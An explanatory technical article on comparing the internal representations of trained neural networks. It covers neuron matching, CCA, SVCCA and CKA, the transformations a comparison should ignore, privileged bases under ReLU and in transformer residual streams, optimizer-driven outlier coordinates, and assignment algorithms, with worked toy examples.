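# Neuron matching and population-level similarity measures (CCA, SVCCA, PWCCA and CKA) for comparing neural networks

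## Representations and what a comparison should ignore

Neuron matching and population-level similarity measures are two ways of comparing the insides of trained neural networks. A neural network passes its input through a series of layers made up of neurons. Each neuron outputs one number, and the numbers from one layer are the input to the next. Training starts with random connection weights and adjusts them until the network does its task well. Two training runs that start from different random weights usually produce networks that perform about equally well but have different weights. Researchers use both methods to find out whether such networks also compute the same intermediate results.

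Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, trained four image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights. Their accuracies on the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, were 58.65%, 58.73%, 58.79% and 58.84%. Such similar accuracies are consistent with two opposite views of the networks' internal representations, which Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021) named in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*. In the "snowflakes" view, every network develops its own representations, incompatible with any other network's. In the "Anna Karenina" view, all successful networks develop similar representations, like the happy families in the first line of Tolstoy's novel, who are all alike.

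Similar performance does not imply similar representations. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved that two models can give almost identical output probabilities while having very different representations. They also found substantial dissimilarity between the representations of some equally good classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour pictures in ten classes.

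An explanation of how a network's parts work in one training run may not hold for the next. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) ask whether training the same language-model architecture on the same data again would produce the same attention heads, the components that move information between words. They retrained small GPT-style models up to 50 times each and looked for the most similar head in the other runs for every head. In one eight-layer model, the average similarity between these matched heads fell from 1.0 in the first layer to about 0.70 in the fifth.

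Results also depend on how similarity is measured. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) corrects similarity scores for the width and depth of the networks. This correction removed much of the large-scale convergence that earlier work had reported between models, but agreement about which inputs are close neighbours remained.

### The activation matrix

To compare two networks, one runs both on the same n inputs and records the outputs of one layer in each. If the first network's layer has p neurons, its representation is an n × p matrix X whose entry in row i and column j is the output of neuron j on input i. The representation of the second network's layer is a matrix Y, which has a row for each of the same n inputs but may have a different number of columns.

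Each row of X belongs to the same picture as the matching row of Y, but the columns have no such correspondence, because neuron 7 of one network has no more to do with neuron 7 of the other than with any other neuron. Subtracting Y from X therefore gives a large difference even when the two layers are identical except for the order of their neurons, as Williams, Kornblith and colleagues (2021) point out in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations*.

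The matrix can be read by columns or by rows. Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017) read it by columns in *SVCCA*. Each neuron is then a vector in n-dimensional space, made up of its responses to all n inputs, and a layer is the subspace that its neurons span, meaning every response pattern that a weighted sum of the neurons can produce. Read by rows, the layer is a cloud of n points in p-dimensional space, one per input, and the distances and angles between points show which inputs get similar responses. Existing measures roughly follow this division. According to the review in *Duality of Bures and Shape Distances with Implications for Comparing Neural Representations* (2023), some learn a mapping that aligns the neurons of one network with those of the other, while others build a table of similarities between inputs for each network and compare the tables.

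Convolutional layers, common in image networks, need a convention for what counts as a neuron. Such a layer applies each filter at every position of the image, and the outputs of one filter form a channel. Li and colleagues count each channel as one neuron, so a row of the matrix stands for one position in one image. Raghu and colleagues do the same when they compare a layer with its counterpart in another network. When they compare layers at different depths, where positions don't line up, they flatten each layer and count every position of every channel as a separate neuron.

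Nearly every measure begins by centering the matrix, which means subtracting each column's mean from that column. This replaces X with HX, where H = I − (1/n)11ᵀ, I is the identity matrix and 1 is a column of n ones. Centering removes any constant offset in a neuron's output and leaves only its variation across inputs. From here on, X and Y are centered.

For two centered columns x and y, the Pearson correlation is

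r(x, y) = ⟨x, y⟩ / (‖x‖ ‖y‖),

the dot product divided by the two lengths. It runs from −1 to 1 and equals the cosine of the angle between the columns. Doubling a neuron's output leaves its correlations as they were, which is the reason Li and colleagues give for choosing this measure.

The other tool is the singular value decomposition (SVD), which writes any matrix X as UΣVᵀ. The columns of V are perpendicular directions in activation space, each a fixed weighted mixture of neurons. The columns of U are the response patterns over the inputs along those directions, scaled to length 1. Σ is a diagonal matrix of singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ 0, which measure how strongly the activations vary along each direction. Direction i explains the share σᵢ² / (σ₁² + σ₂² + …) of the layer's variance. On centered data, these directions are the principal components.

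### The toy layers

Two neurons and four inputs are enough to show how the measures differ, and small enough to check by hand. Let

a = (1, 1, −1, −1)/2, b = (1, −1, 1, −1)/2, c = (1, −1, −1, 1)/2.

Each of these response patterns has mean zero and length 1, and any two are uncorrelated. The square brackets below list the columns of a layer.

| Name | Columns | The four inputs as points |
|---|---|---|
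| Base | [a, b] | corners of a square with side 1 |
| Permuted | [b, a] | the same square, with inputs 2 and 3 exchanged |
| Rotated | [(a+b)/√2, (a−b)/√2] | the same square, standing on a corner |
| Stretched | [10a, b] | corners of a 10-by-1 rectangle |
| Noise pair | [10a, b] against [10a, c] | two 10-by-1 rectangles that differ by an exchange of inputs 3 and 4 |

The stretched layer has singular values 10 and 1, so its first neuron explains 100/101 of the variance, about 99.01%. Both layers of the noise pair contain this same strong neuron. Their weak neurons, b and c, are uncorrelated and represent noise.

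### The ladder of transformations

A similarity index is invariant to a transformation if applying that transformation to a representation leaves the index unchanged. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) surveys the transformations to which existing measures are invariant. Most of the argument depends on four of these transformations.

Permutation reorders the columns of X. No one disputes that a comparison should ignore it, because swapping two neurons along with their incoming and outgoing weights leaves the network's computation unchanged. One-to-one matching ignores permutation by searching for the reordering that best aligns two layers, then comparing them neuron by neuron. Williams and colleagues call it the "most stringent" notion of similarity, but this is strictly true only if one compares raw activations. Matching by correlation also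 ignores the scale of each neuron, so it does not distinguish the base layer from the stretched one.

A rotation, which here includes reflections, replaces X by XQ, where QᵀQ = I. Each new neuron may be a mixture of all the old ones, but all distances and angles between inputs stay the same. Permutations are a special case. What a rotation-invariant index ignores also depends on how the activations are arranged in the matrix. In a flattened convolutional layer, shuffling the positions within the image only reorders columns, so the index does not change. Bansal and colleagues object that this shuffle destroys the image's spatial structure.

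Isotropic scaling multiplies the whole matrix by one positive number, which preserves angles and changes all distances by the same factor. It belongs beside rotation on the ladder more than above it, and linear centered kernel alignment (CKA) is invariant to both. Linear CKA treats the base and rotated representations as equivalent but distinguishes the base from the stretched one, while correlation matching does the reverse. Neither measure's invariances therefore include all of the other's.

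An invertible linear transformation replaces X by XA, where A is any matrix that has an inverse. It can stretch some directions more than others, so it generally preserves neither distances nor angles. The SVD factors A into a rotation, a separate rescaling along each axis, and another rotation. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) infer from this, in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, that an index which ignores both rotations and the rescaling of individual neurons must ignore every invertible linear transformation. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) ignores all of these transformations, so it does not distinguish between the base, permuted, rotated and stretched layers.

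### How much to ignore

Raghu and colleagues favour ignoring any invertible linear transformation of the activations, because the next layer can undo it. If the activations change from X to XA and the following weights from W to A⁻¹W, the product XW is unchanged. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) reports an experiment that made this change to the last hidden layer of a trained classifier. Every prediction stayed the same and no output score moved by more than about 0.000015, yet the cosine similarities between the inputs' representations changed substantially. Nielsen and colleagues give a supporting theorem for the final layer of a broad class of models, including classifiers and language models. If two such models have exactly equal output probabilities, and their final representations and output weights span the whole space, then an invertible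 linear transformation connects their final representations, but the outputs do not determine which one.

Karasan (2026), in *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations*, argues that a statistic meant to describe a model's function must have the same value for every set of weights that computes that function. The architecture determines which changes to the weights preserve the function. In language models that use RMSNorm, a common step that rescales activations, any rotation of the hidden coordinates preserves it, provided the neighbouring weights change to match. In models with LayerNorm, which also subtracts the mean across neurons, the rotation must also leave the mean direction unchanged.

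Karasan shows that parallel analysis breaks the rule. This method decides how many principal components to keep by comparing their variances with those left after shuffling each neuron's values independently. In a test with centering as the only preprocessing, rotation left the components' variances unchanged but changed the number selected for 1,141 of 1,200 text passages, because the shuffled baseline depends on the neuron axes.

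Kornblith and colleagues think that invariance to all invertible linear transformations discards too much information. Part of their argument is a theorem about small samples. When a layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs, and its matrix has full rank, its columns span every possible response pattern, so an index with this invariance gives the same result for all such layers. In the toy example, a, b and c span every centered pattern over four inputs, so any two layers with three independent neurons are invertible transformations of each other, whatever they compute.

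They also object that training itself is not indifferent to stretching. Even in linear models, gradient descent, the standard training procedure, learns first along the directions in which the input varies most. Rotation is different: if the initial weights come from a distribution with no preferred direction, as independent Gaussian weights do, a fixed rotation of the activations leaves the distribution of training paths unchanged. (Nonlinearities that act on each neuron separately complicate the picture, because they single out the neuron axes.)

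Scale also carries information. Kornblith and colleagues plotted the CIFAR-10 test images on the two largest principal components of a layer in two separately trained networks and got similar plots. An index that is invariant to every invertible linear transformation ignores scale, so it gives the noise pair, whose layers agree on nearly all of their variance, the same score as [10b, a] and [10c, a], whose layers agree only on the weak neuron.

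Much of this dispute depends on the purpose of the comparison. Stretching is irrelevant to what a later layer could read out with suitable weights, so invariance to all invertible linear transformations is the natural choice for studying that. But stretching is part of the evidence when the goal is to tell whether two training runs arrived at the same representation, and the small-sample theorem is a good practical reason to be wary of ignoring it.

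The similarity score depends on which transformations the comparison ignores. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) measured how well one layer could reproduce the other in 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 trained image models. The comparison allowed first rotations, then rotations with isotropic scaling, then any affine map, which is a linear map plus a constant shift. Similarity rose in that order in every pair. It could not fall, because each family of maps contains the one before it. A score of 0.9 is therefore weaker evidence of similarity when the index allows more maps.

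Stitching, which Bansal and colleagues adopted from Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi, connects one trained network's early layers to another's later layers through a simple map. Only the map is trained, and the method measures how much accuracy the combined network loses. The map is necessary because connecting the layers directly fails even when the two networks differ only in the order of their neurons.

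## Why a network's neuron axes can matter

Matching neurons between two networks makes sense only if individual neurons are meaningful within their own network. If a neuron is an arbitrary direction in its layer's activation space, there is no reason to expect a matching neuron in the other network. A layer's neuron axes, one per neuron, form a basis for describing its activations. The layer has a privileged basis if rotating these axes changes what the network can compute or learn. Whether it has one depends largely on what the network does to each neuron's output separately.

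### Linear layers and ReLU layers

Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, begin with a network that has two layers of weights and nothing nonlinear between them. For one input x, written as a column, the hidden layer is W₁x and the output is W₂W₁x. The second weights can undo any invertible mixing A of the hidden neurons, as before, and here the first weights can also produce it:

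W₂W₁x = (W₂A⁻¹)(AW₁)x.

Suppose one hidden neuron tracks the brightness of a picture and another its contrast. A 45-degree rotation replaces them with neurons that track the sum and the difference. New weights in the next layer can recover brightness and contrast from these, so the network's behaviour gives no reason to prefer one pair of neurons over the other.

Practical networks apply a nonlinear function to each neuron's output before passing it on. A common choice is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Suppose we rotate the values before the ReLU, z = W₁x, by sending (z₁, z₂) to (z₁ + z₂, z₁ − z₂)/√2. Take two inputs with z = (1, 1) and z = (0, 2). In the original network, the ReLU leaves both unchanged, so later layers can distinguish them. After the rotation they become (√2, 0) and (√2, −√2), and the ReLU turns both into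 (√2, 0), so later layers can't distinguish them, whatever their weights.

The rotation does this damage because it comes before the ReLU. Rotating the ReLU's outputs instead would leave the network's output unchanged if the next weights included the inverse rotation. But the rotated outputs would usually include negative numbers, which a ReLU layer can't produce with any weights. The computation up to the ReLU's outputs therefore has preferred axes, even though a linear readout of them does not.

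### The intertwiner group

Which mixtures does a given nonlinearity tolerate? Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, answer with what they call the intertwiner group. For a function σ applied to each of n neurons, it contains every invertible matrix A for which some invertible matrix B satisfies

σ(Az) = Bσ(z) for every z.

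Mixing the neurons by A before the nonlinearity then has the same effect as mixing them by B afterwards, and multiplying the next layer's weights on the right by B⁻¹ cancels that effect. In a plain feedforward network, one can do this at every hidden layer without changing the function. If σ is the identity, as in the linear network, B = A always works, so the group contains every invertible matrix.

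For the ReLU with two neurons, a few test points settle the matter. Let the first row of A be (p, q) and the first row of B be (b₁, b₂). The condition on the first neuron is

ReLU(pz₁ + qz₂) = b₁ReLU(z₁) + b₂ReLU(z₂).

- At z = (−1, 0) the right side is zero, so p cannot be negative. At z = (0, −1) the same holds for q.
- At z = (1, 0) the equation gives b₁ = p, and at z = (0, 1) it gives b₂ = q.
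- At z = (1, −1) it becomes ReLU(p − q) = p. If p is positive, then p − q = p, so q is zero.

The row therefore has at most one nonzero entry, and that entry is positive. The same is true of the second row, and because A is invertible, the two entries must be in different columns. So A can only rescale each neuron by a positive factor, with or without swapping the two. All such matrices belong to the group, because ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z) for any positive c. With more neurons, applying the same test to two coordinates at a time leads to the same result.

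The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), has an even smaller group, which contains only permutations. Doubling a neuron's input, for example, does not multiply its output by a constant factor. At z = 0 the sigmoid is 0.5 before and after doubling, so the factor would have to be 1, but the sigmoid of 1 is about 0.73 and the sigmoid of 2 is about 0.88. García-Castellanos, Marchetti and colleagues (2024), in *Relative Representations*, note that for GELU, a smoother variant of the ReLU, every allowed matrix is likewise a permutation times a diagonal matrix.

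Godfrey and colleagues also prove a converse for the ReLU. Its symmetry group maps the set of positive neuron axes onto itself, and any finite set of rays with this property must lie along the neuron axes, in the positive or negative direction. The network's symmetries therefore identify its neurons. They also match the invariances of correlation matching, whereas linear CKA is invariant to rotations that are not symmetries of the ReLU.

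### Rotating a trained layer

The algebra addresses only whether the next layer's weights can compensate exactly for a rotation on every possible input. Several later layers, trained together, might still adapt to the rotation well enough on real images.

Godfrey and colleagues trained a five-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 to about 87% accuracy, then multiplied the weights and biases of one layer by a random matrix. In some trials the matrix permuted the channels and rescaled each by a random positive factor, and in others it was a random rotation. They froze the network up to and including that layer, trained the later layers for another 50 passes through the data, and measured the loss of accuracy, which they call the rotation penalty. The penalty was significantly smaller for permuting and rescaling than for rotating. Permuting and rescaling serve as a control because they also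 scramble what the later layers receive, so the extra loss of accuracy from rotation must come from mixing the channels.

Brown and colleagues applied a harsher test to a similar network with 92% accuracy. They rotated the first layer before its ReLU, froze it and retrained everything after it. They then rotated the second layer, froze the first two and retrained the rest, continuing this way through the network. Retraining could not undo the rotations, and accuracy fell further as the rotations reached deeper layers. The damage was similar to that in networks whose early layers kept their untrained random weights. Rotating and freezing a single layer at a time also raised the error significantly, and more so in later layers.

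Rotation did less damage to the first few layers, but this may be little evidence about their axes. Earlier work had found that random features can replace the early layers of a vision network without much loss, so there was less learned structure for a rotation to destroy.

These experiments also do not single out one correct set of axes. If the rotation had been there from the start of training, the layer's weights could have compensated for it, because the product of a fixed rotation and a freely chosen matrix can be any matrix. Training determines which features end up on the axes. After training, the weights fit the points where the ReLUs cut off, and a later rotation spoils that fit.

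### Interpretable units under rotation

Much interpretability research studies neurons one at a time, on the assumption that they are easier to understand than other directions. David Bau and colleagues tested this in 2017 with network dissection, a method that measures how well each unit of a layer aligns with a single predefined concept. They found fewer interpretable units as they rotated the axes of one layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, away from the neurons.

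Godfrey and colleagues asked whether the nonlinearity is responsible. They compared three classifiers trained on ImageNet: a standard ResNet-50, which applies a ReLU to the output of each block of layers; a ResNet-50 without those ReLUs; and a ConvNeXt, a newer design that also lacks a nonlinearity at this point. They rotated each representation gradually, from no rotation to a fully random one. As the rotation increased, the share of interpretable units fell in the standard ResNet-50, stayed level in the one without those ReLUs, and rose in the ConvNeXt.

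This matches the prediction from the intertwiner groups, but the comparison is imperfect because the two networks without the final ReLU had far fewer concept-detecting units to begin with, in any basis, so their shares could not fall as far. The result supports interpreting single neurons in layers with a ReLU, but not in layers without one.

### Outliers in the residual stream

This reasoning applies to only part of a transformer, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer keeps a vector for each token (a word or piece of a word), and each layer computes something from that vector and adds the result back to it. The running vector is called the residual stream, and each of its coordinates counts as a neuron. The layers also contain hidden neurons with their own coordinatewise nonlinearities, and the earlier argument applies to these. The residual stream itself does not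 pass through any such nonlinearity. Layers take input from it and add output to it through full matrices, so the rotations that Karasan describes can leave the model's output unchanged.

Tim Dettmers found that in large transformers certain coordinates take values up to 20 times larger than any other. If the residual stream's axes were arbitrary, a strong feature would be expected to point in a random direction and contribute only about 1/√d of its size to each of the d coordinates. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, found the same pattern in a model with 200 million parameters, where a typical layer had 20 to 60 outlier coordinates out of 1,280. *BERT Busters* (2021) reports that disabling a few such coordinates in the language model BERT significantly disrupts the model, even though this alters less than 0.0001% of its parameters.

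To measure the effect without choosing a threshold, Elhage and colleagues used kurtosis. For one token's vector h, with mean μ over its coordinates, it is

kurtosis = mean of (hⱼ − μ)⁴ / [mean of (hⱼ − μ)²]².

If every feature points in a random direction, the coordinates of h look like draws from a Gaussian distribution, whose kurtosis is 3. A few very large coordinates push the figure far higher. The model's values were well above 3, and after a random rotation of the same activations they were almost exactly 3. (A value of 3 does not prove that the axes are arbitrary, since the features themselves might have Gaussian activations.)

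Elhage and colleagues first suspected that LayerNorm singles out these axes, because its mean subtraction and its separate learned scale for each coordinate both depend on them. But the outliers remained when they replaced LayerNorm with a version of RMSNorm that has a single scale and treats all rotations alike. They next considered rounding errors in the computer's arithmetic. Rotating every matrix of the trained model hardly changed its loss, which is evidence against that explanation.

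They also trained two models with fixed random rotations between the stream and the layers. One model used the same rotation for all layers, and the other used a separate rotation for each connection to the stream. Both performed as well as the ordinary model, and the stream's kurtosis was close to 3 in both. With the shared rotation, however, heavy tails appeared in the coordinates in which the layers compute. These tails almost vanished with independent rotations. Transformers evidently do not need special axes in the stream to work well, and the outliers arise when many layers operate in the same coordinates.

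#### Adam as a cause

That left the optimizer, the procedure that turns gradients into weight updates. Most transformers use Adam, which sets a separate step size for every weight using running averages of that weight's gradient and of its square. This makes Adam's updates depend on the choice of axes, unlike those of plain gradient descent. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) demonstrates this directly on a small matrix-fitting task. Rotating the starting point did not change the result of gradient descent beyond rounding error, but it changed the matrix that Adam found by about a third of its size. Permutations and sign changes did not affect Adam. The rotated runs were not systematically better or worse.

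Elhage and colleagues suspected Adam but did not claim to have proved its role. A follow-up, *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer*, tested this on a model with 12 million parameters. The model reproduced the outliers when trained with Adam and had no privileged basis when trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, ran a broader comparison on GPT-2 models with 130 million parameters. Their optimizer, OrthoAdam, rotates the gradients by a fixed random matrix, applies Adam's rule in those coordinates and rotates the update back. The models below all use a modified attention function that lets attention heads attend to nothing.

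| Optimizer | Normalization | Average kurtosis |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | RMSNorm, one shared scale | 140.0 |
| RMSProp (also sets a step size per weight) | RMSNorm, one shared scale | 70.5 |
| SGD with momentum | RMSNorm, one shared scale | 5.0 |
| SGD without momentum | RMSNorm, one shared scale | 3.2 |
| OrthoAdam | RMSNorm, one shared scale | 3.0 |
| OrthoAdam | RMSNorm, one scale per coordinate | 380.9 |
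| OrthoAdam | LayerNorm | 188.4 |

The SGD results alone would be weak evidence that adaptive optimizers cause the outliers, because the SGD models trained for eight times as long and the one without momentum still predicted text much worse. OrthoAdam provides stronger evidence because its model was about as good as Adam's and had no outliers. Kaul and colleagues call adaptive optimizers the primary cause, but the last two rows complicate that claim. The outliers return even under OrthoAdam when the normalization has a separate scale for each coordinate, and they also return with ordinary attention.

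#### Normalization and what the outliers do

He, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, attribute the extreme outliers to an interaction between normalization layers and optimizers that scale each weight's update separately. Their version of kurtosis measures how unevenly activation size is spread over the neurons, and equals 1 when all are equally active. In a standard 125-million-parameter model, kurtosis fell from 61.4 to 5.1 when they replaced AdamW, a common variant of Adam, with SOAP, which applies the same rule in rotated coordinates. When they kept AdamW but used a redesigned block without the standard normalization layers, kurtosis was 12.0. With both changes, it was 1.2.

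The same pattern holds in a larger model. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, trained models with 1.4 billion parameters and measured excess kurtosis, which is kurtosis minus 3. With Adam it was 1,818.56. Switching most of the weights to Muon, an optimizer that sets all the singular values of an update to 1 and so does not favor the neuron axes, lowered it only to 1,575.12. Also adding a single-scale normalization and an extra matrix next to the word embeddings, which were still trained with Adam, lowered it to 0.04.

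Park and colleagues conclude that outliers result from how people train these models. Outliers may still have a use. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, found coordinates that stay large on nearly every token in Qwen3, GPT-OSS and DeepSeek-V3, and argue that these coordinates control the size of all the others. RMSNorm divides a vector by its root-mean-square size, so one large coordinate shrinks the rest. For example, it leaves (1, 1, 1, 1) unchanged but turns (10, 1, 1, 1) into roughly (1.97, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20). The learned scale that follows suppresses the large coordinate itself. In one model, the scale was as low as 0.004 for the outlier, against about 1 for most other coordinates.

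Qiu and colleagues tested this on models with 2 billion parameters. Capping activations at 100 made training break down, and capping them at 1,000 made the final loss slightly worse. They also added a small gate after each normalization to let the model rescale its activations directly. With the gate, and with Adam still as the optimizer, the outliers shrank and the loss improved slightly. This is consistent with the finding that transformers train equally well with rotations inserted. A model may benefit from one very large direction without needing that direction to lie on an axis, and kurtosis measures only the alignment.

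So a layer without a coordinatewise nonlinearity can still have special axes, for reasons not visible in its input-output function. Godfrey and colleagues acknowledge that the theory of intertwiner groups leaves out such influences, because it describes only the architecture and not the training algorithm.

### Special axes and shared axes

Two networks can each have a privileged basis without having the same neuron axes. Separately trained networks have a convergent basis if they arrive at similar neuron axes, up to order. For example, suppose one network has four hidden neurons, ReLU(x₁), ReLU(−x₁), ReLU(x₂) and ReLU(−x₂). It can return its input unchanged, because subtracting the second neuron from the first gives x₁ and subtracting the fourth from the third gives x₂. A second network, built in the same way from u = (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and v = (x₁ − x₂)/√2, can also return x₁ and x₂, because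 x₁ = (u + v)/√2 and x₂ = (u − v)/√2. The two networks agree on every input, and the ReLUs make the neuron axes privileged in both, but no reordering or rescaling turns the neurons of one into those of the other.

Brown and colleagues likewise conclude from their experiments that the basis matters in a trained network, but that good performance does not require one particular basis. In transformers, the axes of the residual stream may differ between runs by much more than their order. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, reports that the streams of independently trained models differ by essentially a random rotation, and that fitting one rotation per pair of models is enough to map feature directions from one model to the other. One-to-one matching can succeed only where the axes themselves recur across runs.

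## How neurons are matched across networks

Neuron matching means finding pairs of neurons, one from each network, that respond similarly. The basic procedure is to record the activations of a layer from each network on the same inputs, correlate every neuron in one layer with every neuron in the other, pair the neurons, and average the correlations of the pairs. Methods differ mainly in how they pair neurons.

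### From activations to a correlation matrix

Li and colleagues ran their networks on the whole ImageNet validation set and correlated the responses of each neuron in one network with those of each neuron in the same layer of another. For the first layer, which has 96 channels, this gives a 96 × 96 matrix C whose entry in row i and column j is r(xᵢ, yⱼ). If every column of X and Y is centered and scaled to length 1, C equals XᵀY. The diagonal of C has no special meaning at first, but a successful matching reorders the second network's neurons so that the high correlations fall on it.

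Treating a channel as one neuron keeps the problem small. Each channel in that first layer covers 55 × 55 positions, so counting every position separately would give 290,400 neurons instead of 96. The running time of the usual matching algorithms grows with the cube of the number of neurons.

The correlations keep their signs, so a neuron paired with its exact negative scores −1. This suits the ReLU because changing a neuron's sign is not one of its symmetries. Li and colleagues also repeated the matching with mutual information, which measures how much knowing one neuron's output reduces uncertainty about the other's and can detect nonlinear dependence that correlation misses.

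### Pairing with and without shared partners

Suppose two layers of three neurons have these correlations:

| | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| x₂ | 0.65 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| x₃ | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

Semi-matching takes the largest entry in each row. It pairs x₁ and x₂ with y₁, and x₃ with y₃, for an average of (0.7 + 0.65 + 0.5)/3 ≈ 0.617. This uses y₁ twice and leaves y₂ out. The result also depends on which network the matching starts from. Starting from the second network means taking the largest entry in each column (0.7, 0.6 and 0.5), for an average of 0.6.

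One-to-one matching uses every row and column exactly once. The best matching pairs x₁ with y₂, x₂ with y₁ and x₃ with y₃, for an average correlation of (0.6 + 0.65 + 0.5)/3 ≈ 0.583. Repeatedly taking the highest remaining correlation does not find this matching. It pairs x₁ with y₁ at 0.7, then x₃ with y₃ at 0.5, which leaves x₂ with y₂ at 0.3, for an average of 0.5. The best matching has a higher average because it lowers the correlation for x₁ by 0.1 but raises the one for x₂ by 0.35.

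Semi-matching always gives an average correlation at least as high as one-to-one matching, because semi-matching also allows every one-to-one pairing. Where the two methods give a neuron different partners, the one-to-one partner is often much less correlated with it. Li and colleagues suggest that this happens when networks use different numbers of neurons for the same subspace. For example, if one network uses six filters to cover a subspace of human faces and the other uses five, one-to-one matching leaves the sixth filter with an almost unrelated partner. A low correlation in a one-to-one matching is therefore weak evidence that the other network lacks the feature.

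Both methods pick high values from many estimated correlations, and some of those are high by chance. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025) guards against this with a version of semi-matching that uses one set of inputs to choose partners and another to compute their average correlation.

### Finding the best of p! matchings

Two layers of p neurons have p! possible one-to-one matchings. For 96 channels that is about 10¹⁵⁰, far too many to check individually. But finding the best one is an assignment problem, which standard algorithms can solve in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of p.

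Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, explain why the best matching can be found efficiently. A matching can be written as a matrix P of weights, where Pᵢⱼ is 1 if xᵢ and yⱼ are paired and 0 otherwise, so every row and column sums to 1. The total correlation is the sum of Pᵢⱼ r(xᵢ, yⱼ) over all i and j. If the weights can instead take any value from 0 to 1, with the same row and column sums, the allowed matrices form a convex shape with flat sides. The Birkhoff–von Neumann theorem shows that the corners of this shape are exactly the permutation matrices, which are the original one-to-one matchings. Because the total is linear in the weights, it reaches its maximum at a corner, so allowing fractions cannot raise the best total. Allowing them does turn a search through 10¹⁵⁰ matchings into a linear program with 96² = 9,216 unknowns, which standard solvers handle easily.

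A short proof can also show that a given matching is optimal. It assigns each neuron a number so that the two numbers in any possible pair add up to at least that pair's correlation. A one-to-one matching uses each neuron once, so its total correlation cannot exceed the sum of all the numbers. In the example, 0.6, 0.55 and 0.5 for x₁, x₂ and x₃, and 0.1, 0 and 0 for y₁, y₂ and y₃, satisfy the condition. These numbers sum to 1.75, as do the correlations 0.6, 0.65 and 0.5 of the matching above, so none of the other five matchings can do better. The Hungarian algorithm, which Harold Kuhn published in 1955, adjusts the numbers and the pairs until the sum of the numbers equals the total correlation.

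Williams and colleagues use a related algorithm by Jonker and Volgenant, whose running time grows as p³. Computing the correlations takes time proportional to np², which is the larger term when there are more inputs (n) than neurons (p). Li and colleagues instead name the Hopcroft–Karp algorithm, which in its standard form maximizes the number of pairs and ignores their weights. Any neuron in one network can be paired with any neuron in the other, so many matchings have the maximum number of pairs, and the standard algorithm would not find the one with the best correlations.

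The guarantee covers one layer at a time and doesn't extend to matching whole networks by their weights. Matching whole networks is useful for merging, which averages the weights of several trained networks to get a single model. *Deep Model Merging* (Khan, Nief and colleagues, 2024) describes a method by Ainsworth and colleagues that reorders the neurons in every layer to make two networks' weight matrices as similar as possible. Reordering one layer changes the weights on both sides of it, so the best order for each layer depends on the order of its neighbours. This joint problem is NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time, so Ainsworth and colleagues find an approximate solution.

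### Permutations and rotations

One can also measure how far apart two layers remain after the best alignment, instead of averaging correlations. For two layers of equal width, the one-to-one matching distance is

matching distance = min ‖X − YP‖ over all permutation matrices P.

Here ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The Procrustes distance is the same minimization over a larger set:

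Procrustes distance = min ‖X − YQ‖ over all rotations Q.

Permutations are a special case of rotations, so the best rotation aligns two layers at least as well as the best permutation does. The matching distance is therefore never smaller than the Procrustes distance, and the two are equal when some permutation aligns the layers as well as the best rotation does.

Expanding the square shows how to compute both. A rotation does not change the norm of Y, so

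‖X − YQ‖² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2 tr(XᵀYQ),

where tr is the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries. Minimizing either distance means maximizing this trace. For a permutation, the trace is a sum of p entries of XᵀY with one from each row and column, which is the assignment problem again. For rotations there is a closed formula. If XᵀY has the singular value decomposition UΣVᵀ, the best rotation is Q = VUᵀ, and the trace is then the sum of the singular values.

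For the base and rotated toy layers, XᵀY has rows (0.707, 0.707) and (0.707, −0.707). The best permutation selects the two off-diagonal entries, which sum to 1.414. Both singular values are 1, so the best rotation reaches 2, which is a perfect alignment.

The table gives the results for all the toy layers. Each of the first three rows compares a layer with the base, and the last row compares the two layers of the noise pair. For the distances, each matrix is scaled to norm 1.

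| Comparison | Average matched correlation | Matching distance | Procrustes distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permuted | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Rotated | 0.707 | 0.765 | 0 |
| Stretched | 1 | 0.672 | 0.672 |
| Noise pair | 0.5 | 0.141 | 0.141 |

The two distances differ only for the rotated layer. The other rows show that rescaling each neuron first matters as much as the choice of distance. Correlation matching ignores the stretching, but the distances register it because neither a permutation nor a rotation can undo it. In the noise pair, correlation gives the strong and the weak neuron equal weight, so the unrelated weak neurons halve the score. The distances weight neurons by their variance, so the weak neurons hardly affect them. A matching score of 0.5 can therefore mean that half the neurons have no counterpart, even though those neurons account for about 1% of the variance.

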